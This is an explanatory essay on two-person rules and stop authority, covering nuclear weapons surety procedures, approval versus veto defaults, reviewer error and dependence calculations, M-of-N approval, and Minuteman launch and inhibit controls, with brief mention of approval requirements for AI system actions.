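# Two-person rules and the authority to stop automated and AI-controlled systems

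## What does a two-person rule require?

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people for a given action or for access to a given thing. Nuclear forces apply such rules to weapons, governments to cryptographic keys, banks to payments, and computing companies to commands that could wipe out data. The reasoning is much the same everywhere. Some acts do so much harm when they go wrong, or when the wrong person does them, that nobody should be able to do them alone. The rule therefore adds a second party that checks, approves or can stop what the first party does. This second party may be a person, team, organisation or machine.

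The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), usually cited as Air Force Instruction 91-104, is the classic statement of the two-person rule for teams working on nuclear weapons, such as two technicians replacing a part in a storage vault. The rule was meant to make it impossible for anyone working alone to do something wrong or unauthorised to a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. A service member who ignored the instruction's main provisions committed an offence under military law.

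In 2020 the U.S. Air Force merged that instruction and several related ones into a longer document, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it revised in April 2022. The new document kept the requirements for the two technicians almost word for word but changed the stated aim. The rule now exists to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something wrong, which is a weaker aim and probably a more accurate one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order that governs the department's and its contractors' work on nuclear explosives, similarly acknowledges that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that no one can guarantee.

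### What the two technicians must be able to do

Each technician must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the surety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have finished the training, and be assigned to the particular job. Surety is the military's word for safety, security and control together. The 2020 instruction requires an instructor to repeat the training every 15 months and each trainee to take a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, with a pass mark of 80 per cent.

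The certificate comes from the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's screening scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015), only people who demonstrate reliability are certified, and their superiors keep evaluating them while they hold the certificate. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a guide from a recruitment site for people with security clearances, says candidates must be dependable, mentally alert, technically proficient and able to work in an emergency. They must also show emotional stability, integrity, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Some of these traits affect whether a person might betray the service, and others affect whether a loyal person might make mistakes when tired.

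The second technician can act as a check only if he can detect a wrong act. A cook with a spotless record could stand in the vault all day and not notice that his companion had connected the wrong cable. For the same reason, someone who does not qualify for a team, such as a visiting electrician, may enter only under the escort of a full two-person team, so that two people in the room can tell whether work is being done correctly.

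Detecting an error or unauthorised act is of little use unless team members have a duty to act on it. The U.S. Air Force requires them to "take immediate, positive steps to prevent or stop" an incorrect procedure or unauthorised act, and to report the deviation to a supervisor. They do not need to ask permission first, and the duty applies even if the colleague has a higher rank. This is a simple form of stop authority, which is a recognised right, with a working means, to halt something without first getting someone else's consent.

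The technicians work in a no-lone zone, an area where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage the weapon, even if that person touches nothing, and everyone who notices a violation must report it. Losing sight of a colleague for a moment is not a violation if that colleague had no chance to do harm. When more than two people are maintaining the zone, the instruction allows one of them to shut the door of a lavatory inside it, provided that the lavatory gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why.

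The people who control entry to the zone must also follow the two-person rule, but they may not count as partners for anyone inside. Otherwise a guard at the door could count as the second person without seeing any of the work.

The 2013 text allowed deviations only when the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorised them or when an emergency immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon. Exercises that rehearse a war plan do not count as emergencies, presumably because people could use the haste and urgency of a drill as an excuse to deviate. The U.S. Air Force has since added an exception for maintenance at missile launch control centres. Once a team has removed all the critical components, a single qualified person may watch a certain door, provided that two combination locks secure it and no one ever knows both combinations, which partly makes up for the absence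 of a second person.

The programme also restricts people with interim certification, a provisional status for those whose screening is not yet complete. An interim-certified technician may work in a team, but two of them may not form one. The instruction gives no reason, but the likely one is that each member is the safeguard against the other. A team of two provisional members would include nobody whom the service had fully vetted. An interim-certified pilot also may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, because there is no second person in the cockpit and the service has to rely on full screening instead.

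### Four jobs for a second person

The two technicians do several jobs for each other at once. Other two-person rules require only one or two of these jobs. It helps to consider each job separately, because rules that involve two people can provide very different amounts of protection.

The least a two-person rule can require of the second person is to be present. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's definition, *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, no lone individual should have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. When the rule never leaves one person alone with the protected item, it is called two-person integrity. The US government applies this form to its most sensitive cryptographic keys. The key material is kept in a safe with two locks, no one holds both combinations, and two cleared people stay with the material whenever it is out. The two-person cockpit rule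 that many airlines adopted in 2015 also required mainly presence, with a crew member sitting in whenever one pilot left.

Under a maker-checker rule, which is common in banks, one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) reviews and releases it. The software prevents the same login from doing both. The two employees do not have to meet, but the checker must compare the amount and recipient with something, such as the customer's original instruction. A checker who clicks "release" without looking meets the software's requirement for a second login but has not checked the payment.

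A two-person rule can also require joint action, so that the thing physically cannot happen unless both people take part. The usual example is a missile launch. *Two-man rule*, a reference entry on nuclear command from President and the Bomb, describes American launch hardware that needs two keys turned within a short interval, in switches too far apart for one person to reach. Minuteman missiles also require a vote by a separate crew. Joint action is hard for one person to get around, but the second person need not understand or evaluate anything before turning the key, and the requirement won't stop two people who share a false belief.

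Finally, the second person may hold a veto. Some password managers offer emergency access, which lets an account owner name a trusted contact who can ask to open the account if the owner falls ill or dies. The software then notifies the owner and waits a set number of days before giving the contact access, unless the owner refuses.

On the weapons team, the second person must be present, check the first person's actions and have the power to stop them. A bank's checker does not have to be present. For any two-person rule, it helps to ask which of these jobs the second person actually has, and whether he or she has the knowledge and the means to do it.

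### Malice and honest error

Two-person rules are meant to stop people who intend harm, such as a thief, a saboteur or an officer who has lost his mind, and to catch the mistakes of people who mean well. People often treat these two purposes as one. An older American order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, used a single rule against both accidental and unauthorised actions. It called for two people with technical knowledge, each in a position to detect errors in the task.

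Present policy treats deliberate and inadvertent acts separately. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) has one standard for the deliberate arming, launching or releasing of weapons and another for the inadvertent kind. The U.S. Department of Energy goes further by requiring different measures for each. Against an unintended detonation, it requires a measure that interrupts every credible chain of events and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. Two measures that depend on each other to work count as one. Against malevolent acts, it requires a combination of measures suited to the site and the operation, without fixing a number, and leaves the details to a separate order, its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

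The same department ranks its safety measures: removing the hazard comes first, then engineered features, then administrative measures, which are used only where engineering is inadequate. A second person is presumably an administrative measure, so the two-person rule would rank near the bottom, as an addition to a good design.

The right second person depends on whether the rule is meant to prevent malice or catch honest errors. To prevent malice, the second person has to be someone the first cannot recruit, fool or intimidate. Background screening helps, and so does pairing people who are not close friends and did not choose each other, since close friends are the most able to plan a theft together. The protection comes largely from making a would-be saboteur find an accomplice, and from the knowledge that somebody is watching. Loyalty hardly matters for catching honest errors. That requires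 someone who knows the task well, looks at the work afresh and is comfortable telling a colleague of twenty years that they have skipped a step. Two old friends may do this very well.

Specialist knowledge can disqualify someone from a two-person team. The U.S. Air Force's 2020 instruction bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any team that might get access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone could defeat the controls on a weapon. These people would be excellent at checking honest work, but they would also know how to misuse a moment alone. Similarly, the people who keep and account for tamper seals must not be the people who install them. This division does little to catch a badly fitted seal, but it makes it harder for an installer to replace a broken one in secret.

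A two-person rule written to prevent theft may do little to catch mistakes, and vice versa. An armed guard with a clean record deters theft but will not spot a wiring error, while a skilled engineer down the corridor will find the error but may not stop a colleague from stealing the design. The Air Force tries to get both kinds of protection from the same two technicians, which is why its list of conditions is so long.

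### Approval, veto and what silence means

The second person in a two-person rule may hold either an approval power, where nothing happens until they say yes, or a veto, where the action goes ahead unless they say no in time. The two work almost alike while everyone is awake and paying attention. They differ when no answer arrives, whether because the checker is asleep, the message was lost, or there were forty other requests in the queue. The system's default outcome is what it does when no answer arrives.

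The standard source for the distinction is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, where a computer on the vehicle could take over part of the operator's job. It sets out ten levels of automation, according to how the work is divided between the computer and the human. At level one, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. The computer supplies options at level two, recommends one at level three, and selects an action that the human is free to ignore at level four. At level seven and above, the computer acts and informs the human afterwards, if at all.

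Approval and veto are adjacent levels in the middle of the scale. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. A version of the scale that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000 instead describes level six as a "restricted time to veto", which suggests the human has less time. If the operator's radio link fails, a machine at level five waits for approval, while one at level six carries on.

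Multi-party authorization, a common safeguard in computing, is a simple form of approval. If an administrator asks to delete a company's backups, the system holds the command until another administrator agrees. An attacker with one stolen password therefore can't delete the backups, and if the second administrator is on holiday, the backups stay where they are. Companies have begun to require similar approval for actions by AI systems. The emergency-access feature in a password manager has the opposite default, granting access unless the owner refuses, because it has to work when the owner can no longer answer.

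Which default is better depends on whether a missed danger, where the second party lets a harmful action through, does more harm than a false stop, where it blocks a harmless one. Silence produces missed dangers under a veto rule, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects, and false stops under an approval rule, because the action waits for consent. A second party who is obstructive or bribed can also cause false stops by withholding consent. The U.S. Department of Energy lists "denial of authorized use" as a threat alongside unauthorised use.

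Requiring approval also assumes that nothing bad happens while everyone waits. This is true of a bank payment but not of an aircraft in flight or a half-finished chemical reaction. Such systems need a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, which is not always the same as being switched off. When something goes wrong, the two technicians in the vault must maintain the two-person rule until authorised people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. Likewise, when a critical fault appears on an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force requires its people to stop work and then isolate the weapons from the fault before anyone looks for the cause. They may have to unload the weapons, or disconnect the signal lines and make the release system mechanically safe.

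### Where the rule runs out

The American two-person rule covers everyone who handles a weapon or carries out an order, but not the person who gives the order. This is because the standard against deliberate launch in the U.S. Department of Defense manual has an exception for "emergency war orders" and for direction by "competent authority".

In a launch control centre, two officers compare the codes in a message with codes that they hold, and both must take part in the launch. They check that the order is genuine, but the procedure does not require them to judge whether it is wise. Higher up, military staff confirm that the person on the line is the president. The president may consult the secretary of defense, generals or anyone else, but no law or procedure requires any of them to consent. An officer may refuse a plainly unlawful order, as elsewhere in the military, but this is a matter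 of individual conscience and military law rather than a step in the launch procedure.

The usual defence of letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is that a second person might not be able to approve it in time. With missiles on the way, the president might have only minutes, and the person whose approval the law required could be dead or out of reach. The default would then be no response, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to attack the second person first. Critics answer that the president also has sole authority when no missile is coming, when there would be hours or days to ask someone else, and when the president may be mistaken, misinformed or unwell. American procedure doesn't require a second person to approve the decision to launch a first strike in peacetime, although it requires two people to change a part on the bomb.

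## How much protection can a second person add?

A second person may prevent missed dangers but may also cause false stops. Whether adding one is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose one reviewer lets a harmful action through with probability m and blocks a harmless one with probability f. If a second reviewer with the same error rates works independently and both must approve, a harmful action gets through only if both miss it, so the probability of a missed danger falls from m to m². Both approve a harmless action with probability (1 − f)², so the probability that at least one blocks it rises from f to 1 − (1 − f)², which equals 2f − f².

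The opposite rule lets the action go ahead unless both people object. The rate of false stops then falls to f², while the rate of missed dangers rises to 2m − m². If m and f are both 20 per cent, requiring both people to approve produces 4 per cent missed dangers and 36 per cent false stops. Requiring both to object swaps the two figures.

### What the mistakes cost

Suppose that 60 per cent of proposed actions are good, with a value of 10 each, and 40 per cent are bad, with a value of −100 each. Each reviewer independently approves 80 per cent of the good actions and 20 per cent of the bad ones. (This 20 per cent error rate is illustrative, not a measurement of real checkers.) With one reviewer, the average value of a proposed action is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 4.8 − 8 = −3.2.

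| Rule | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Value if a bad action costs 100 | Value if a bad action costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act, no review | 100% | 100% | −34 | 2 |
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Two, both must approve | 64% | 4% | 2.24 | 3.68 |
| Two, both must object to stop it | 96% | 36% | −8.64 | 4.32 |
| Never act | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If a bad action causes a loss of 100, an organisation with one reviewer would do better to give up the activity, but adding a second approver makes it worth continuing. If the loss is only 10, the second approver does slightly more harm than good, and the best of these rules stops an action only if both people object.

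Requiring both reviewers to approve becomes the better rule when a bad action costs more than 15. Compared with a single reviewer, two approvers block a further 16 per cent of the bad actions and a further 16 per cent of the good ones. The lost good actions are worth 0.6 × 0.16 × 10, or 0.96, and the extra bad actions blocked would have cost the same amount at 15 each. Acting without any review would also break even at that cost. So if reviewers err equally often in both directions, it is better to require both to approve when acting without review would lose money on average, and to require both to object before blocking an action when it would make money.

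Some actions are too dangerous to allow even with two reviewers. With one reviewer, allowing the activity is better than never acting only if a bad action does less than 60 units of harm. The limit is 240 with two reviewers and 960 with three. It quadruples with each extra reviewer because these reviewers are four times as likely to approve a good action as a bad one.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

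In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two general structures for approving projects. In a hierarchy, a higher office considers only what a lower office has approved, so a project needs both approvals when there are two levels. In a polyarchy, a project that one office rejects can go to another and proceeds as soon as any office accepts it, so two offices stop a project only if both reject it. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

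The development of an American nuclear missile shows how a polyarchy can save a project that one party rejects. Blanken and Lepore (2012) recount in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* that the U.S. Navy wanted a small one-megaton device for its Polaris missile. By Edward Teller's account, representatives of the Los Alamos laboratory said it could not be done, and he promised that the rival Livermore laboratory would deliver it in five years. A submarine test-fired the resulting missile in May 1962. If the navy had needed both laboratories to agree, the refusal from Los Alamos would have ended the project.

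Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, summarised the stakes as the ratio of the expected loss from bad projects to the expected gain from good ones if an organisation accepted every project. In the example above, the ratio is 40 to 6, or about 6.7, when a bad action causes a loss of 100, and 4 to 6, or about 0.67, when the loss is 10. They found that when reviewers are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one, approval should require more than a bare majority if the ratio is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The break-even loss of 15, where the ratio is 1, is the two-person case of this result.

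Real reviewers may err more in one direction than the other. Let g be the probability that a reviewer approves a good action and b the probability that he or she approves a bad one. A second approver then helps if

(expected loss from bad actions) × b(1 − b) > (expected gain from good actions) × g(1 − g).

The left side is what the second person saves by objecting to bad actions that the first approved, and the right side is what he or she wastes by objecting to good ones. If a reviewer almost never blocks good work, g is close to 1 and the right side is close to zero, so the only significant drawback is the time the reviewer spends.

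A hierarchy also saves reviewing time. In the example, the second reviewer sees only the 56 per cent of actions that the first approves, so the pair carries out 1.56 reviews per action instead of two. If each bad action does 100 units of harm, the arrangement is worthwhile as long as the burden of a review is less than about 1.44 units. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence causes delay, and that a hierarchy delays accepted projects the most. The second reviewer also knows that the first has approved the action, which may make it harder to judge afresh.

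These results assume that everyone wants the same outcome and that each person's error rate stays the same whatever the rule, but either assumption could be wrong. In 1986 Sah and Stiglitz allowed for reviewers who change their standards according to the organisation they work in, and a person who expects a colleague to check everything might well let more through.

The people involved do not share an aim when the rule exists to stop someone disloyal. Blanken and Lepore describe the political commissars of the early Soviet army, who had to countersign every military order to make it valid. They were meant to keep the officers loyal, but they left commanders with less freedom in the middle of a war. A 20 per cent error rate has little meaning for a signatory who has taken a bribe. A dishonest applicant can also try again. If two approvers judge every attempt afresh and together miss 4 per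 cent of bad ones, someone who submits ten has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one through. With a single reviewer who misses 20 per cent, the chance would be 89 per cent.

### When the second person repeats the mistake

Multiplying two people's error rates gives the chance that both will err only if their errors are independent. Two people who read the same faulty display or learned the same wrong procedure may well make the same mistake. Dependence is the degree to which one party's error makes the other's more likely.

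The usual equations for dependence come from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980 draft, completed in 1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often people make mistakes in a sequence of tasks. Analysts draw the sequence as a branching tree, give each step an error probability, and raise the probability of a later error if an earlier step has gone wrong. The size of the increase depends on which of five levels of dependence they choose, based on how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in time and place.

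In the table, N is the probability that the second person would err if the two people were independent. For the last column, we assume that a bad action causes a loss of 100 and that false stops are fixed at 36 per cent.

| Dependence | Probability that the second errs if the first has | Result when N = 0.2 | Both miss a bad action | Value of two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.24 |
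| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 1.92 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.314 | 0.063 | 1.33 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.96 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −4.16 |

High dependence triples the rate at which bad actions get through, and never acting is again the better choice. Under complete dependence the pair does even worse than one reviewer, because the second person catches no bad actions that the first missed and still blocks some good ones. These results assume that the two reviewers' mistaken objections are independent, which is harsh on the pair, since people who share oversights probably share some mistaken objections too. If high dependence applies to both kinds of error, false stops fall from 36 to 28 per cent and the value rises to −0.48, which is still a loss.

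Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrote the five equations as one. If the first person has erred, the second errs with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *a* is the degree of dependence, written as a fraction. It is as if the second person copied the first in a share *a* of cases and judged alone, with error probability *N*, in the rest. The value of *a* is 5 per cent for low dependence, about 14 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. In the example, two approvers are no longer worthwhile once *a* passes 35 per cent, with false stops again held fixed.

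Dependence matters most when both people are very good at their jobs. Suppose each errs once in a thousand times. If they are independent, they will err together once in a million times. Even low dependence raises this to about 51 in a million, and high dependence to about 500. However skilled, a second person can reduce missed dangers at most 20-fold under low dependence and twofold under high dependence. Beyond a certain point, making two careful people more independent therefore helps more than making them more careful.

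### How far to trust the equations

Swain and Guttmann drew their error probabilities for individual tasks from many sources, including nuclear plants and simulators, military and industrial records, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. They thought the results good enough to compare equipment and procedures within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. Much less evidence supports the dependence equations. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for the 5, 14 and 50 per cent figures, and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

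Yang and Park have begun to estimate the degree of dependence from experiments. They analysed student operators who used a simplified simulator to raise a reactor's power from 2 to 50 per cent. Professional operators also took part in the wider project, but they made too few errors to analyse. For various pairs of actions, Yang and Park calculated the degree of dependence from how often a student who failed the earlier action also failed the later one. The results for eight example pairs ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence.

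That is a reason to doubt the handbook's lower figures, but not a strong one, because each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. All eight pairs include at least one double failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often dependence is low or absent.

The estimates also depend heavily on an assumed base rate. Yang and Park assumed that a student unaffected by earlier mistakes would fail an action once in a thousand attempts, a standard figure from another reliability method. Yet students failed one of the actions in about a third of trials. Using that as that action's base rate would cut the estimated dependence for one pair from 53 to about 30 per cent. Yang and Park avoided the observed rates because earlier mistakes may already have inflated them, so the right figure probably lies in between.

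More importantly for two-person rules, the study measured how a student's failure at one action is related to the same student's failure at the next. A student who misunderstands the procedure carries that misunderstanding into the next step, and a weak student may fail both steps simply through lack of ability. A fresh colleague might have neither problem. The experiment therefore does not show whether 5 or 50 per cent is closer to the truth for two reviewers.

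Later methods pay more attention to why errors occur together. In a model the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2021, analysts work out how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next, instead of just counting what the two actions have in common.

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the power industry, released in final form in 2025. Older methods could require analysts to examine tens of thousands of combinations of errors. With the new one, analysts look for a believable scenario in which a single misunderstanding defeats several actions. For example, a crew might not realise in time that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps need protection. Analysts add this shared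 misunderstanding to the risk model as a separate event. Engineers already treat equipment this way when one cause, such as a flood, can disable two pumps, which they call a common-cause failure.

The new method still relies on judgement. Since no analyst can think of every shared cause, Thornsbury and colleagues set a minimum probability that a whole set of actions will fail, however small the calculated figure. They also recommend an allowance for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. If there is more than an hour to recover, they raise a guideline figure of 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 because it is very uncertain. If there is less time, they multiply by ten, because extra staff might not arrive soon enough to correct the crew. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw but asked for better documentation of how analysts identify shared causes, the central part of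 the method.

### Two out of three

Many organisations name more approvers than they need and let any sufficient number of them agree. This is M-of-N approval, where N now stands for the number of people and M for the number who must say yes. If each approves an action with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the action goes ahead is

the sum, for j from M to N, of C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j),

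where C(N, j) is the number of ways of choosing j people from N. Requiring both of two people to approve is 2-of-2, and stopping an action only if both object is 1-of-2. The same reviewers as before give the following results in groups of three.

| Approvals needed | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Value if a bad action costs 100 | Value if a bad action costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
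| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | −13.57 | 4.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 1.22 | 4.96 |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 2.75 | 3.04 |

Two-of-three approval nearly halves both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer, which no rule with only two people can do. It is the best choice in the table when the loss from a bad action is 10. When the loss is 100, it does worse than requiring approval from two out of two, because any two careless reviewers among the three can let a bad action through.

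Organisations often choose two out of three for the more practical reason that approvers go on holiday. If each approver is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, a two-out-of-two rule delays 19 per cent of requests, and a two-out-of-three rule delays about 3 per cent.

A rule that requires two approvals gets weaker as the pool of possible approvers grows. Suppose that any two of ten managers may approve a payment, that the applicant can ask all ten, and that each manager independently has a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad payment. A bad payment then has a 62 per cent chance of being approved, so the rule offers much less protection than one reviewer whose refusal is final. The remedy is to assign each request to two particular people and make a refusal from either one final.

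Sah and Stiglitz showed that a bigger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. They also found that better reviewers can work under a rule closer to a simple majority, provided that they are as likely to reject a good action as to approve a bad one. If the reviewers in the example erred only 5 per cent of the time, requiring two approvals out of three would be better than requiring all three, by 5.67 to 5.14, even with a loss of 100 from each bad action. Good reviewers seldom approve anything bad, so requiring the third approval would mostly block good actions.

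### When a third person is worth adding

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz argued that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if each does better than chance. Only cost prevents this. In the running example, perfect decisions would be worth 6 per action, because the organisation would take every good action and no bad one.

Blanken and Lepore give a test for when an extra unit is worth its cost. Suppose a military task is worth V, each unit succeeds with probability p, and fielding a unit costs C. A second independent unit is worth adding if (1 − p)pV exceeds C, because it makes a difference only when the first fails and the second succeeds. By the same reasoning, a third is worth adding if (1 − p)²pV exceeds C. If independent reviewers each catch 80 per cent of bad actions, the second catches a further 16 per cent and the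 third only 3.2 per cent.

Unlike spare military units, approvers can also block good actions. If each bad action causes a loss of 100, a third approver prevents a loss of 1.28 per action by catching bad ones but causes a loss of 0.77 by blocking good ones. The net gain of 0.51 is less than a tenth of the 5.44 gained from the second approver.

A shared source of error can remove even that. If 5 per cent of bad actions come with a forged record that fools anyone who relies on it, and each approver still misses 20 per cent of bad actions overall, the forgeries account for a quarter of each approver's misses. Two approvers then let through 7.4 per cent of bad actions and three let through 5.4 per cent. Adding more approvers who rely on the same record could never bring the rate below 5 per cent. If false stops remain independent, two approvers are worth 0.89 per action and three are worth 0.92,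 so the third adds 0.03 before subtracting the cost of their time.

Blanken and Lepore therefore distinguish true redundancy, where identical units do the same job, from mission overlap, where different units can each do the job in their own way. Their standard example of overlap is the American nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, which an enemy would find hard to defeat with a single tactic. In the most favourable case, the second unit succeeds whenever the first fails, and it is worth adding if (1 − p)V is greater than C. This condition is easier to meet than the one for independent units.

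In the forged-record case, the equivalent would be a second reviewer who ignores the record and phones the customer. If this reviewer also misses 20 per cent of bad actions, but for unrelated reasons, the pair lets through 4 per cent of them and is again worth 2.24, more than twice the value of three people who all read the same record.

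## How is the power to start, stop and restart divided?

Approval rules determine whether an action may begin. A system that keeps running also needs someone who can stop it and someone who decides when it may restart. Designers often give these powers to different people.

The emergency handle in a railway carriage illustrates most of the choices about who can stop and restart a system. Any passenger may pull it without permission, although pulling it for no good reason is usually an offence. On older trains the handle lets air out of the pipe that holds the brakes off, so the train stops whether or not the driver agrees. On many newer trains it sounds an alarm in the cab, and the driver can delay braking until the train is out of a tunnel. European rules require the brakes to come on if the driver does not respond within about ten seconds. Once the train has stopped, the crew, not the passenger,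 decide when it moves again.

Whoever designs a stop therefore has to decide who may use it, whether they need a reason, what it does to the system, whether it works independently of the system's own controls, who can overrule it, and who may restart the system. Designers face the same decisions with rockets that stray off course, stock exchanges that halt trading, and AI systems.

### How a Minuteman launch begins

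The Minuteman III is the American land-based nuclear missile. A squadron has 50 missiles in separate silos and five underground launch control centres, each with a two-officer crew. Adkins explains in *ICBM Command and Control* that buried cables connect the centres and silos, so any crew can monitor and command any missile in its squadron. The crews can therefore check one another, and if an attack destroys some centres, the rest can take over their missiles.

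When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it. They keep the authentication codes and launch keys in a small red safe. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, a technical account based largely on the recollections of a retired chief master sergeant, each crew secures this safe with two combination locks so that neither officer can open it alone.

The crew then enables the missile, which makes it ready to accept a launch command. This step requires an unlock code that the crew receives only in the launch order. Blair (2015), a former launch officer and later a Princeton researcher, says that before 1977 the crews already knew the code, which was eight zeros. The U.S. Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman.

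Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that shows the code switches set to eight zeros under normal conditions. He also quotes an official history of 1977, which describes removing the enable code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". Whether or not the eight zeros count as a code, this history supports his main claim that crews had previously held everything they needed to launch. The U.S. Air Force wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, and it removed the code to compensate for having only one person awake.

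The final step is the key turn. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes officers strapping themselves into their chairs, reading codes aloud to each other and turning their keys in unison, in switches 12 feet apart. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same distance for the Minuteman II, an earlier model. Since the mid-1990s, the two officers have worked at a single console. Wiese says in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that the crew must now turn a key and three other switches at the same time. Each of the crew's four hands presumably turns one.

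All this produces only one launch vote. A crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, but a launch takes two different votes, according to a caption in 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The second comes from another control centre or from an aircraft carrying the airborne launch control system. Two officers who conspired to launch missiles would therefore need help from outside their capsule.

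### How another crew can stop it

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), a crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command to enable or launch a missile must immediately try to inhibit the launch by sending a command that blocks it. The rules do not require the crew to consult a commander first. They also set a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes, so that other crews have time to notice a single launch command and inhibit it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the minimum at six hours for one version of the control system.

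Neither set of rules covers what happens when the timer runs out. But a time limit for inhibiting a single vote would have little purpose if that vote could never take effect, so a single vote that nobody inhibits may eventually launch the missile. An officer Wiese interviewed said that "one crew can't launch by themselves", but this may be true only while other crews can respond.

The rules for a squadron with only one working centre follow the same pattern. Normally at least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one can, its crew must erase the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code for inhibiting, so that it can stop a launch but not start one. The crew does not have to erase the codes if a team goes out to lock the missiles by hand. In a crisis, commanders may restore the launch codes, but only after putting a second crew in the same centre.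 Both crews must then authenticate an order before acting on it.

An inhibit command depends on the system it is meant to stop, because it travels through the same network as a launch command and the missile's guidance computer must receive and process it. The silo therefore also has a safety switch that somebody has to lock by hand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) explains that this switch opens a circuit, so a launch command cannot ignite the first-stage motor. Maintenance workers lock it soon after entering and remove the key. The U.S. Air Force also requires someone to lock the switch if a missile can't respond to an inhibit command, unless a fault has already put the missile in a mode that prevents launch.

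Missile crews test the inhibit command every day, and more realistically than the enable command. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes an enable test that uses a harmless test code and moves a device in the missile to just short of its armed position. The inhibit test uses the real code, because an inhibit command that has only worked with a test code might fail when a crew needs it.

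Several control centres can lose contact with their missiles at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a fault at an air base in Wyoming in October 2010 disrupted communication between a squadron's five control centres and its 50 missiles, and that crews took about 45 minutes to isolate it. According to American Forces Press Service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, one centre appeared to have transmitted out of turn, which left the crews with information they could not verify. Security forces took several hours to inspect every silo.

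The disruption lasted longer than the one-vote timer's 30-minute minimum. A rogue crew still might not have been able to launch a missile, because the fault might have blocked its vote too. But five crews give less protection if they all depend on one network.

### Preventing a launch and guaranteeing one

If an inhibit command always prevailed, a single crew could prevent the president from launching a missile. Wiese describes two opposing aims. "Nuclear surety" means preventing any launch the president has not ordered, and "positive control" means being able to carry out a launch the president has ordered, despite any obstacle. The missile system is meant to achieve both by letting any crew attempt to inhibit a launch and letting several crews together override that attempt.

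A rough calculation shows why the designers did not simply name two particular crews. Suppose an attack leaves each of the five crews with an even chance of surviving, independently of the others. A particular pair would both survive only 25 per cent of the time, but at least two of the five would survive 81 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in peacetime each crew has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting an unauthorised launch. At least one of the five would do so about once in 200 cases, and at least two only about once in 100,000. (These probabilities are illustrative, and the last one assumes that the crews aren't conspiring.)

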